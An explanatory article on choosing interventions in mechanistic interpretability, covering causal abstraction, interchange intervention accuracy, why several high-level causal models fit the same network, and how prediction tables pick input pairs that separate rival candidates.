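# Choosing interventions that tell rival high-level causal models of a neural network apart

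## High-level causal models and how interventions test them

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Anyone who has the network can read its weights and every number it computes along the way (its activations), but researchers still need a description short enough for a person to follow, such as "it adds the first two numbers, then adds the third". They also need evidence that the network works that way and doesn't merely produce the same answers. Researchers can write such a description as a causal model with a handful of variables, then test it by changing the network's inputs or activations and comparing the result with the model's prediction. Several different descriptions often pass the same tests, so telling them apart is a problem of experimental design that requires choosing interventions for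 that purpose.

### Causal models, interventions and alignments

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values, plus one rule per variable that computes its value from the values of others. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), a theoretical paper that recasts many interpretability methods in causal terms, gives essentially this definition. If the rules contain no loops, running the model means fixing the inputs and computing the other variables in order.

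Unlike a formula for the output, a causal model also predicts what happens when someone sets a variable by hand. An intervention replaces that variable's rule with a constant and leaves every other rule alone. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) illustrate this in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* with a circuit of four binary inputs. One gate outputs 1 if the first two inputs are equal, another does the same for the last two, and a final gate outputs 1 if those two gates have the same value. If an intervention holds the second gate at 1, the output equals the first gate's value and no longer depends on the last two inputs.

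A neural network is a causal model in which each neuron is a variable and the weights and activation function determine its value. The network $\mathcal{L}$ (low-level) and the short description of it $\mathcal{H}$ (high-level) are therefore both causal models, at different levels of detail, and we can compare them exactly. An alignment connects them. It assigns each high-level variable $X$ a set $\Pi_X$ of neurons and a map $\pi_X$ that computes the value of $X$ from those neurons' activations. The sets don't overlap, and some neurons may not belong to any of them.

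Geiger, Harding and Icard built by hand a network that matches the circuit of equality gates. The alignment assigns the first gate to two hidden neurons, which compute $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$. For any input, these neurons hold the same value exactly when $x_1 = x_2$, so the map assigns the gate 1 when their values are equal and 0 when they differ. Trained networks rarely represent a quantity in its own neurons. More often, the quantity corresponds to a direction or subspace of the activations that spans many neurons, and the alignment then picks out that subspace instead of a set of neurons.

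When does the description count as correct? The requirement is that intervening and translating give the same result in either order:

$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)\big) = \mathrm{Run}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

Here $i$ is an intervention on the network, $\omega(i)$ is its counterpart in the high-level model, and $\tau$ applies all the maps $\pi_X$ at once. On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the outcome. On the right, we translate the intervention first and then run the high-level model. If the two sides match for every intervention that has a high-level counterpart, $\mathcal{H}$ is a causal abstraction of $\mathcal{L}$. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, describe a range of closely related notions of abstraction and report no consensus on which suits which situation, though all of them share some form of this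 consistency condition.

A candidate is a high-level model together with its alignment. The candidate set consists of the candidates that the evidence so far has not contradicted.

### Four candidates for a network that adds

Suppose a network receives three digits $a$, $b$, $c$ and outputs their sum. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) used this example in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* to test the hypothesis that a network first adds two of the numbers at some internal location and then adds the third. Suppose also that there are four proposals for what one internal site holds.

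| Candidate | The site holds | The rest of the network |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | $a + b$ | adds $c$ |
| H2 | $b + c$ | adds $a$ |
| H3 | $a$ | adds $b$ and $c$ |
| H4 | $a + b + c$ | passes the sum to the output |

Any digit that the site does not hold reaches the output by another route. All four candidates therefore predict the correct answer for each of the 1,000 possible inputs, so no test of the network's ordinary behaviour can favour one of them.

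### The interchange intervention

To favour one candidate model over the others, an experiment needs to disturb the site. The result of writing arbitrary numbers into it would be hard to interpret, because an arbitrary activation vector has no meaning under any of the candidates. An interchange intervention instead replaces the site's activations on one input, the base, with its activations on another, the source, which do have a meaning under every candidate. With the original paper's pair, base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 6), the intervention works as follows.

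1. Run the network on the source, (4, 5, 6), and store the activations at the site.
2. Run the network on the base, (1, 2, 3), but overwrite the site with the stored activations. Everything downstream computes as usual from there.
3. Do the same in the high-level model. Under H1 the site's variable takes the value 4 + 5 = 9, the base still supplies the third digit, and the model outputs 9 + 3 = 12.
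4. Compare the two outputs.

If the network outputs 12, H1 has passed a test that it could have failed. H2 has also passed, because it predicts 1 + 5 + 6 = 12. Interpretability researchers often call this kind of intervention activation patching.

One test proves little, so researchers run many and report the share that the candidate gets right. This is the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. For a high-level variable $X$ and a set $D$ of input pairs, with base $\mathbf{x}$ and source $\mathbf{x}'$,

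$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(\mathbf{x},\,\mathbf{x}') \in D} \mathbb{1}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\Pi_X \leftarrow \mathbf{x}'}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathcal{H}_{X \leftarrow \mathbf{x}'}(\mathbf{x})\Big]$$

where the subscript means "with this part set to the value it has on $\mathbf{x}'$", and the bracket counts 1 if the outputs agree and 0 if they don't. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, defined it over all ordered pairs of inputs. For three digits that is already a million pairs. For anything larger one has to sample.

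The same paper gives an example of a tiny network whose IIA is well below its ordinary accuracy. The network computes the logical AND of two inputs, $p$ and $q$. In the high-level model, one hidden neuron represents $p$ and another represents $q$. The first neuron actually computes $0.45p + 0.05q$ and the second $0.05p + 0.5q$, so each also depends slightly on the other input. The network outputs "true" if their sum exceeds 1, which happens only when $p = q = 1$ and the sum is 1.05, so it is correct on all four possible inputs. However, if the first neuron's value in a run on the base $p = q = 1$ is replaced with its value from the source $p = 1$, $q = 0$, it drops from 0.5 to 0.45. The sum is then exactly 1, and the network outputs "false" where the high-level model outputs "true". Six of the 32 possible interventions (two neurons, each with 16 ordered pairs of inputs) fail in this way.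 The IIA is therefore 81.25%, which shows that the high-level model describes the network's internals only approximately, even though the network's accuracy is 100%.

IIA is an average over $D$, so any flaw in $D$ affects it. If base and source are always the same input, overwriting the site changes nothing and IIA is just the network's accuracy on the task, as Geiger and colleagues point out in their theoretical paper. On such a set, H1, H2, H3 and H4 would all score 100% for a network that adds correctly. A high IIA supports one candidate over another only to the extent that $D$ contains pairs on which the two predict different outputs.

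Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) tested these candidates on a real network in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, an old 12-layer language model, to add three numbers between 1 and 10, then measured IIA layer by layer for seven hypotheses: each number alone, each pair summed, and the whole sum. The single-number hypotheses did well up to about layer 4, and by layer 11 only the whole sum did. In the layers between, the sum of the first two numbers beat the other two pair sums, probably because GPT-2 processes text left to right and has no access to the third number when it processes the second. All the hypotheses except the whole sum were only partly accurate in those layers.

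The whole sum scored perfectly at every layer, including early ones where presumably nothing had been added yet. This happened because Pîslar and colleagues searched for a separate 256-dimensional subspace for each hypothesis, and a subspace that large can carry everything about the input that the output depends on. Swapping all of that information also swaps the answer, whether or not any addition has happened. Because each hypothesis had its own subspace, several could hold at once, so they were not strictly rivals. Fixing a single site, as in the digit example, makes H1 to H4 rivals.

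### Three levels of evidence

An experimenter can watch what a network outputs, edit what goes into it, or overwrite what is inside it.

Observing a network without intervening is the easiest way to test a causal model of it, but also the weakest. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with an image task. Each image holds three handwritten digits. The first is a pointer that selects one of the other two, and the correct label is whether the selected digit is large (5 or more). In the observed images, large digits are reddish and small ones greenish, so a network that uses shape and a network that uses colour label every image identically. Ordinary image classifiers trained on up to 60,000 such images reached zero error on held-out images of the same kind. But they had learned to use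 colour, and when the experimenters changed a single digit, the classifiers disagreed with the shape-based label on 26% of the edits.

More images of the same kind would not have helped. Suppose two candidates fit everything observed but disagree on a share $d$ of the possible interventions. Wherever they disagree, an observer's conclusion can match at most one of them, so it must differ from at least one candidate on a share of at least $d/2$. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove a bound of this form for every method that learns from observation alone, and it does not shrink as the data grow. In the digit example, H1 and H3 disagree whenever base and source have different middle digits, which is nine pairs in ten if all pairs are equally likely. Anyone who chooses between H1 and H3 from the network's sums alone therefore risks being wrong about at least 45% of interchange interventions.

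Examining activations without changing them is still only observation. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some quantity from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. In the paper with the addition example, Geiger and colleagues construct a network in which a probe finds information that plays no causal role. Similarly, a probe might well recover $c$ from the site in the adding network even if H1 is true and nothing downstream uses $c$ from there.

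Editing inputs goes further, since it can create combinations that never occur in the data, such as a large green digit. It shows which features of the input the output depends on, which was enough to identify the colour-reading classifiers. It reveals nothing new about the adding network, because an edited triple of digits is just another triple, and the four candidates give the same output for every triple. The candidates differ only in the intermediate quantity they compute, so distinguishing them requires overwriting the site.

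A successful overwrite supports a narrower claim than people tend to draw from it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests. If activations at some layer predict refusal, then refusal is decodable there. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, then intervening there affects refusal under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt written to get around the refusal). Other mechanisms may be compatible with the same results, and which ones can be ruled out depends on which interventions one was able to try. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

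### The design problem

It can take too long to run every base with every source at every site and keep the candidates that survive. Even the toy network has a million ordered pairs of base and source for one site. A language model has far more inputs and far more places to intervene, and sometimes a person has to judge each output. Access may also be limited. For example, an outside auditor who can only send prompts can edit only the inputs.

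Khanzadeh and colleagues start with a set of candidate models and an intervention family, meaning the interventions that the experimenter is able or allowed to run. They give each intervention a cost that grows with how far it departs from the observed case, so recolouring a digit slightly has a lower cost than swapping it for another digit. An intervention counts only if its cost is within a ceiling, which they call the radius, and a budget limits the total cost. After each intervention, the experimenter rules out the candidates that predicted a different outcome, then decides whether to stop and, if not, which intervention to run next.

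If the outcomes are free of noise, only a separating intervention, one on which at least two surviving candidates predict different results, can tell the candidates apart. The experimenter therefore chooses the next intervention from the separating ones, weighing how many candidates each is likely to remove against the resources it requires. A natural point to stop is when no intervention within the radius separates any two survivors.

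The search can stop there with several candidates left, even if they describe the network differently, as long as they agree on every intervention in the family up to the cost limit. How much that agreement is worth depends heavily on the family. If it contains only input edits, H1, H2, H3 and H4 agree on every available intervention, so the search on the adding network ends before any candidate is ruled out. If it also contains interchange interventions at the site, every pair of the four disagrees on at least one intervention.

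## Why several high-level models fit the same network

The adding network has four candidate models only because the example listed four. A trained network comes with no such list, so the number of rivals depends on how many descriptions would pass the usual tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted these descriptions for networks small enough to check every possibility.

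### Counting every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. Researchers usually explain such a network in one of two ways. Some first look for a circuit, meaning a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself, and then interpret its neurons. Others start from an algorithm and look for neurons that carry its variables. Méloux and colleagues searched exhaustively using both methods.

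The circuit search deleted neurons and connections in every possible combination and ran what was left as a standalone network. It found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. Each circuit was then examined layer by layer to list every way of labelling its neurons with logic gates (AND, OR and so on) that agreed with the activations on the data. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such labellings each, and 45,543 in total.

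Only two algorithms were tested, each building XOR out of simpler gates in a different way, and their intermediate variables were matched to every possible group of neurons. Not counting redundant variants, 159 alignments had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, including some for each algorithm. The IIA was computed over every pair of base and source inputs, so more sampling could not have lowered it.

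The pattern held when they repeated the count on other networks trained to compute a single gate.

| Counted in each network | Average |
|---|---|
| Circuits with perfect accuracy | 52.3 |
| Gate labellings per circuit | 2,270 |
| Algorithms with a perfect alignment | 2.70 |
| Perfect alignments per algorithm | 2.84 |

The first figure is a lower bound, because the search in these runs covered only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network's components. Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, presumably because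 the network then has less spare capacity. Training to a lower error made only a modest difference.

All of these are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models might behave differently. The most realistic network they tested was a larger one that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help much, since in their experiments this criterion could not narrow the candidates to one, and it is hard to see why one extra neuron should rule out a different account of how the network works.

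An experiment could probably separate many of the labelled circuits among these explanations, because they only had to match activations on ordinary runs. For example, two of the labellings that the paper lists for a circuit in another XOR network differ only at the output neuron, which receives values from two neurons, $u$ and $v$. In both labellings, $u$ is 1 when the inputs are equal, and $v$ is 1 unless both inputs are 1. The output is "not $u$" in one labelling and "$v$ and not $u$" in the other.

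| Inputs | $u$ | $v$ | "not $u$" | "$v$ and not $u$" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| none | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The labellings disagree only in the last row, which no input produces but an interchange intervention can. The intervention runs the network on the base input (0, 1), which gives $u = 0$, and replaces $v$ with 0, its value on the source input (1, 1). One labelling predicts an output of 1 and the other predicts 0, so the network's actual output rules out at least one of them.

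The algorithms with perfect alignments are harder to separate, since they have already passed the interchange interventions on each of their variables. Some of them aren't even different. In the same XOR network, 4 of the 56 formulas that Méloux and colleagues listed had perfect alignments, 12 alignments in total. Two of the four formulas are

$$(A \lor B) \land \lnot(A \land B) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lnot\big((A \land B) \lor \lnot(A \lor B)\big)$$

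where $\land$ is "and", $\lor$ is "or" and $\lnot$ is "not". They use the same neurons, and each variable in one formula is the negation of a variable in the other. Copying "$A$ or $B$" from source to base has exactly the same effect as copying its negation, so the two formulas predict the same output for every interchange intervention. A count of algorithms can therefore overstate the number of real rivals.

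There is also a way to put more pressure on circuits. A circuit carries an implicit claim that the rest of the network doesn't matter, and running the circuit alone says little about that. One can instead treat the whole circuit as a single component and everything else as its environment, then transplant activations between a normal run and a run on a corrupted input. This gives four questions:

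- Sufficiency: does the circuit's normal activity restore the behaviour in a corrupted run?
- Necessity: does the circuit's corrupted activity destroy the behaviour in a normal run?
- Completeness: does the behaviour stay absent when only the environment's activity is normal?
- Independence: does the behaviour survive when only the environment's activity is corrupted?

Tests of sufficiency and necessity transplant the circuit's activations, while tests of completeness and independence transplant the environment's. On a toy network with four inputs, interventions had already helped to compare the competing subcircuits, but several subcircuits still got perfect scores for both sufficiency and necessity. A single subcircuit scored highest on both completeness and independence. This determined which neurons to include but not which connections, because versions of that subcircuit with the same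 neurons and different connections scored the same on all four tests.

### Different circuits, one computation

It may not matter that the connections remain undecided. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked whether circuits that look different also compute different things. They tested five Pythia language models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a simple copying task. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five words again. The correct continuation is the target word.

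The task stays the same whichever words fill the prompt, so they varied how common the words were. They split the vocabulary into four bands by frequency in the training data and added a control condition in which common words appeared more often, as in ordinary text. For each model and condition, they extracted three circuits, 75 in total, with an automated method called ACDC. ACDC goes through the connections between the model's components and replaces each connection's value with its value on a corrupted prompt. If the model's output distribution barely changes, ACDC drops the connection.

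Circuits for rare words were larger in all but the smallest model, which suggests some specialisation. But circuits from the same frequency band overlapped only slightly more than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5% of their combined connections on average, compared with 36.6% for two from different bands. Most of the variation between circuits therefore appears even within a single band.

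To test for specialisation, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the connections that appeared in all five conditions as a core. They then added the connections found in only one band and measured how much accuracy improved on that band and on the others. Connections specialised for rare words, for example, should help mainly with rare words. But the average improvement on the other conditions was 81% to 97% as large as on the band itself. The band-specific connections achieved 0% accuracy on their own, and only 1–2% of them reappeared consistently when the extraction was repeated. A slightly larger core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Interchange interventions across bands also indicated that the models represent the copied information in the same way whether the words are rare or common.

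A negative result like this is only convincing if the tests can detect specialisation when it exists. To check this, the researchers trained small transformers (the architecture behind current language models) on an artificial task with two rules, one to copy from the prompt and one to answer from memory. Separate tests had confirmed that the two rules relied on different components in six of these models, and the pipeline used for the negative result found both structural and functional differences in those six. The main result is still limited, because the tests could miss very small effects and did not cover specialisation at particular word positions or inside a component.

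Two circuits may both implement the same high-level model, such as "find the earlier occurrence and copy what came next". No experiment is then needed to choose between them as high-level models. They are still rivals for someone who wants to know which connections the network relies on, but the test has to be strict enough to distinguish them. Keeping every outgoing connection of each selected component, instead of only the selected connections, can raise measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hide the differences.

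### Alignments without restrictions

Rival models can also arise from the choice of alignment. With enough freedom in that choice, almost any high-level model can fit the network, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*.

In their setting an alignment includes an invertible function $\phi$ that converts a layer's activations into an equally long list of coordinates, and each high-level variable gets some of those coordinates. To intervene, one converts the activations from both runs, copies the variable's coordinates from source to base, converts back with $\phi^{-1}$ and lets the network continue. Distributed alignment search, a widely used method, finds $\phi$ by gradient descent and usually restricts it to linear functions, in effect rotations. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity. Without it, Sutter and colleagues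 need five assumptions:

1. One can list the possible inputs, as with text or digital images.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, so no layer loses information.
3. In every layer, and for every possible output, some activation vector makes the rest of the network produce that output.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each high-level variable a neuron of its own, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
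5. The network solves the task.

They argue that these assumptions are reasonable in practice, and prove that, ignoring rounding, randomly initialised transformers satisfy the second almost surely. Under these assumptions, every algorithm that solves the task has some $\phi$ with which it passes all interchange interventions. The construction is easiest to follow on the adding network, using a whole layer that still carries all three digits.

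1. The 1,000 inputs produce 1,000 different activation vectors. Choose $\phi$ so that every single coordinate takes a different value on each of them. Any one coordinate then identifies the whole input.
2. Give one coordinate to the high-level variable. Whether that variable is $a$, $a + b$ or anything else, a lookup table can read its value from the coordinate.
3. Copy that coordinate from the source (4, 5, 6) to the base (1, 2, 3). The result mixes coordinates from two inputs, which never happens in an ordinary run, so we are still free to decide where $\phi^{-1}$ sends it.
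4. The mixture identifies both inputs, and therefore determines what the high-level model predicts: 12 under H1, or 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 under H3. To make H3 fit, let $\phi^{-1}$ send the mixture to an unused activation vector from which the network outputs 9. The third assumption ensures that there is one, and there are enough of them to give each mixture its own, so $\phi$ stays invertible.
5. If the high-level model has variables in several layers, repeat this layer by layer.

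The function $\phi$ now does all the arithmetic, and the rest of the network only converts the vector it receives into an output. If each has its own $\phi$, H1, H2, H3 and H4 can all have an IIA of 100% on the same network. These results don't contradict each other, because each alignment writes a different vector into the network for the same pair of inputs. A single overwrite at a fixed site tested all four predictions, but here each overwrite tests only one candidate's prediction and doesn't count against the other three.

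The theorem shows only that such a $\phi$ exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn one, using a reversible neural network as the non-linear $\phi$. In their first task, a network sees two pairs of vectors and decides whether the vectors within each pair are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. The natural algorithm computes the two equalities first. Its IIA fell substantially in the network's third layer with linear alignments, but was close to perfect in every layer with non-linear ones. Non-linear alignments also gave it an IIA above 80% on an untrained network with random weights. Another algorithm, which copies the first vector and does the rest later, stayed at about 50% with every type of alignment. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the $\phi$ they used, so what they could learn fell short of what the theorem allows.

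The second task used Pythia networks with 31 to 410 million parameters. A sentence introduces two people, one of them gives something to the other, and the network has to name the recipient. The high-level model has one variable, which records the order of the names. Only the networks with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but the high-level model aligned perfectly with randomly initialised networks of every size, and to a lesser degree with the trained networks that had failed to learn the task. The 410-million-parameter network only began to learn it around training step 3,000, yet an eight-layer $\phi$ gave nearly perfect IIA throughout training.

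Sutter and colleagues discuss two responses to this problem, restricting the alignments and testing them on new pairs of inputs, and their experiments give each some support. Linear alignments reached near-perfect IIA only on the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their IIA tracked the model's own performance during training. The high scores above were already measured on pairs not used to fit $\phi$, so ordinary held-out data did not expose the problem. But when the test sentences used names that never appeared in the fitting data, the alignment's IIA was low. Held-out pairs therefore need to include new material, not just new combinations of familiar material.

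Neither restriction has a firm justification yet. Some information in language models seems to have a non-linear form, such as days of the week arranged in a circle, and a linear alignment could miss a correct high-level model that depends on it. Linear alignments can also be too permissive. In some cases their IIA exceeded the network's accuracy on the task, which suggests that the alignment itself had learned part of the task. The 256-dimensional subspaces in Pîslar and colleagues' work were linear too, and the whole sum still fitted every layer of GPT-2. Researchers had a similar argument about how powerful a probe should be and never settled it.

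I expect an experimenter would do better to fix the class of alignments and the size of the subspace before comparing candidates, and to run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If a candidate scores as well on the untrained copy, its score is not evidence of what the network learned.

### Hypotheses that are too coarse to fail

Some rivals survive because the hypothesis being tested specifies too little. This is easiest to see with causal scrubbing, which tests whether the details that should be irrelevant under a hypothesis actually are. For example, under the hypothesis that part of a network only checks whether a number is at least 3, replacing that part's activations on the number 5 with its activations on the number 8 should make no difference. Causal scrubbing makes all the swaps the hypothesis permits, choosing replacements at random, and compares the network's average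 loss (its average error on the task) before and after. If the loss changes, something in the hypothesis is wrong.

The test can't distinguish extensionally equivalent hypotheses, which give the same output for every input, unless they also describe the intermediate steps. For example, quicksort and mergesort sort a list by different steps. Someone who believes that a network uses quicksort might write the hypothesis as a single step that turns a list into a sorted list. The test then permits swaps only between lists with the same sorted version, and these don't change the output whichever algorithm the network uses. If the hypothesis instead describes each step of quicksort, the test permits different swaps, and a network that uses mergesort would fail.

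The adding network works the same way. "It adds three digits" allows swaps only between inputs with the same sum, and H1 to H4 all pass. H1 also allows swapping the site's activations between inputs with the same $a + b$. If the base is (1, 2, 3) and the site's activations come from (0, 3, 3), H1 predicts that the output stays 6. Under H3 the site holds $a$, so the output changes to 0 + 2 + 3 = 5.

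More seriously, causal scrubbing can accept a hypothesis that gets the network's outputs wrong. This happens when the swaps improve some answers and worsen others, leaving the average loss unchanged. Suppose a network outputs its input bit, but the correct labels are random coin flips, so the network is wrong half the time. The false hypothesis "the output doesn't depend on the input" permits replacing each bit with a random one. This changes half of the outputs, but the network is still wrong half the time, so its average loss is the same.

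One remedy is to choose the permitted swap that makes the hypothesis look worst, instead of averaging over random swaps. This is a fair test because no permitted swap should matter if the hypothesis is true. In the coin-flip example, giving the network the wrong bit each time raises the error from 50% to 100%. However, the worst case is a poorer measure than the average of how wrong a hypothesis is. Comparing the outputs before and after the swap for each input would also catch the problem, but it penalises a hypothesis for leaving out random interference that has no effect on average performance. Whether that penalty is unfair depends on the purpose, since a mechanism with no average effect in one dataset may matter in another.

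Choosing the worst swap doesn't help with the sorting example, because every permitted swap leaves the output unchanged. The only solution is a more detailed hypothesis.

### Which rivals an experiment can separate

Sometimes rival models remain unresolved only because nobody has run a feasible intervention on which they differ. An experimenter who can overwrite a neuron can tell "not $u$" from "$v$ and not $u$", and interventions at a fixed site can tell H1 to H4 apart. Rivals that fit because of unrestricted alignments can also become separable once the experimenter limits the alignments and uses suitable new pairs.

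Other rival models differ only on interventions that the experimenter cannot perform. An auditor who can only send inputs to the XOR network has four inputs to try, and both labellings of the output neuron give the right answer on all of them. Khanzadeh and colleagues' bound on observation implies that repeating those inputs would never help. Even full access to the activations may not be enough if the budget or the method is too narrow. Méloux and colleagues measure IIA by overwriting one variable at a time, so candidates that disagree only when two variables change together can both score 100%. In such cases, an experimenter can at most report both models and say what kind of access would separate them.

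Finally, some rivals agree on every intervention, like the two XOR formulas with negated variables. Méloux and colleagues mention a similar case in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics start from different quantities but make identical predictions. One can pick whichever is easier to work with. They also consider a more pragmatic position, that several explanations are acceptable as long as each one lets people predict and control the network. This position is safe if the explanations agree on every intervention. If they differ on an intervention that nobody can run today, the position stops being safe when someone gains the access to run it, or when the network reaches the same state without an intervention.

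When two candidate models make predictions about the same overwrite, an experimenter can often find out which of these situations applies before running the network. The predictions come from the high-level models, which are small enough to evaluate on many pairs of inputs with very little compute.

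## Choosing input pairs on which the candidates disagree

A prediction table lists what each candidate predicts for many pairs of inputs, with one row per pair and one column per candidate. The separating pairs, whose rows contain at least two different entries, are the ones worth running experiments on.

### The prediction table

Take the adding network again, with base digits $a, b, c$ and source digits $a', b', c'$. The source supplies the digits that the site carries, so H1 predicts $a' + b' + c$, H2 predicts $a + b' + c'$, H3 predicts $a' + b + c$ and H4 predicts $a' + b' + c'$. For the base (1, 2, 3), three possible sources give these rows:

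| Source | H1 | H2 | H3 | H4 | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 12 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| (4, 5, 9) | 12 | 15 | 9 | 18 | 6 |
| (4, 2, 3) | 9 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 6 |

The last column is the network's ordinary output on the base, which is also the output we would see after intervening if nothing downstream used the site. We include it because a candidate that predicts this output can pass even at an unused site, as H2 would in the third row.

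The first row doesn't separate H1 from H2. Changing the source's last digit from 6 to 9 separates all four candidates, so if the network adds without error, that single intervention leaves at most one of them. To see why the first pair fails, subtract the two predictions:

$$(a' + b' + c) - (a + b' + c') = (a' - a) - (c' - c)$$

A pair separates H1 from H2 exactly when $a' - a$ differs from $c' - c$. In the first row both differences are 3. To find how often random digits fail in this way, note that a difference of $k$ arises in $10 - |k|$ of the 100 possible pairs of digits. The probability that both differences are equal is therefore

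$$\sum_{k=-9}^{9} \left(\frac{10 - |k|}{100}\right)^2 = \frac{670}{10{,}000} = 6.7\%$$

The same subtraction gives a condition for every other pair of candidates.

| Candidates | Separated when | Random pairs that fail |
|---|---|---|
| H1 and H2 | $a' - a \neq c' - c$ | 6.7% |
| H1 and H3 | $b' \neq b$ | 10% |
| H1 and H4 | $c' \neq c$ | 10% |
| H2 and H3 | $(b' - b) + (c' - c) \neq a' - a$ | 5.5% |
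| H2 and H4 | $a' \neq a$ | 10% |
| H3 and H4 | $(b' - b) + (c' - c) \neq 0$ | 6.7% |

Only 59% of random pairs meet all six conditions, and the rest leave at least two candidates tied. When no feasible pair separates all the candidates, the experimenter has to rank pairs that split them in different ways, usually by how much information each is expected to provide.

### When the output is only yes or no

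Random pairs work fairly well here because the network outputs the whole sum. Suppose it only answers the question "is the sum at least 14?". Different sums now often give the same answer:

| Source | H1 | H2 | H3 | H4 | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 5, 9) | no (12) | yes (15) | no (9) | yes (18) | no (6) |
| (8, 7, 1) | yes (18) | no (9) | no (13) | yes (16) | no (6) |

A yes/no answer splits the candidates into at most two groups, so telling four apart takes at least two pairs. These two are enough because each candidate predicts a different sequence of answers. But H3 predicts "no" both times, and a site with no effect would also give "no" both times. A third pair whose source starts with 9 would distinguish these two cases, since H3 then predicts 9 + 2 + 3 = 14.

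With this output, the share of random pairs that separates H1 from H2 falls from 93.3% to 38.9%, and the share that separates H1 from H3 falls from 90% to 27%.

### How random pairs hide a wrong candidate

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) averages over all the pairs tested, including those that cannot tell two candidates apart. Let $s$ be the share of pairs that separate candidates $A$ and $B$. On every other pair they make the same prediction, so they are both right or both wrong, and those pairs contribute equally to their scores. The whole difference comes from the separating pairs:

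$$\mathrm{IIA}_A - \mathrm{IIA}_B = s\,\big(\mathrm{IIA}_A^{\mathrm{sep}} - \mathrm{IIA}_B^{\mathrm{sep}}\big)$$

Here "sep" marks the score on separating pairs only. These scores lie between 0 and 1, so the two overall scores can differ by at most $s$. If $A$ is exactly right, $B$ is wrong on every separating pair and right on all the others, so $B$ scores $1 - s$.

This dilution can give a wrong candidate a high score. If H1 is exactly true of the adding network, H3 scores 10% on random pairs when the network outputs the sum, but 73% when it outputs yes or no. If two candidates disagree on only 5% of pairs and one is exactly right, the other scores 95%, and someone who tested only the wrong one would probably accept it.

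Scores on separating pairs should therefore appear separately. For any two candidates, a useful report gives the number of separating pairs and how often the network's output matched the first, the second or neither. At most one candidate can match on each pair, so their scores add up to at most 100%. The overall IIA is still needed because both candidates may fail on the pairs where they agree.

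The bound assumes that one overwrite tests both predictions, so it doesn't apply when each candidate has its own alignment. The experimenter can still score each candidate on the pairs where their predictions differ.

### Four models of a price check

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, compared four candidates on a yes/no task. They studied Alpaca, an early instruction-following language model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt gives a price bracket and an amount, and the model should say yes only if the amount is within the bracket. All four candidates solve the task perfectly, but they compute different things along the way:

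- Left boundary: whether the amount is above the lower bound.
- Left and right boundary: whether it is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound, as two variables.
- Mid-point distance: the middle of the bracket, which the model then compares with the amount.
- Bracket identity: the lower and upper bounds together, as one variable.

For each candidate, Wu and colleagues drew random bases and sources and ran the candidate to get the expected answers. In their worked example, the base has the amount \$1.50 and a bracket from \$2.50 to \$7.50, and the source has the amount \$9.50 and a bracket from \$3.50 to \$8.50. The table shows the candidates' predictions for that pair and for a second pair, whose two brackets differ in width.

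| Base | Source | Left boundary | Mid-point distance | Bracket identity | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| \$1.50 in 2.50–7.50 | \$9.50 in 3.50–8.50 | yes | no | no | no |
| \$7.00 in 2.00–8.00 | \$4.00 in 3.00–6.00 | yes | yes | no | yes |

In the first row, the left-boundary candidate copies "above the lower bound" from the source. The base amount is also below its own upper bound, so the predicted answer changes to yes. The other two candidates compare \$1.50 with the new mid-point or the new bracket and still predict no. They can never disagree when both brackets are \$5 wide, because moving the mid-point then has the same effect as moving the whole bracket. These two candidates make different predictions on the second pair.

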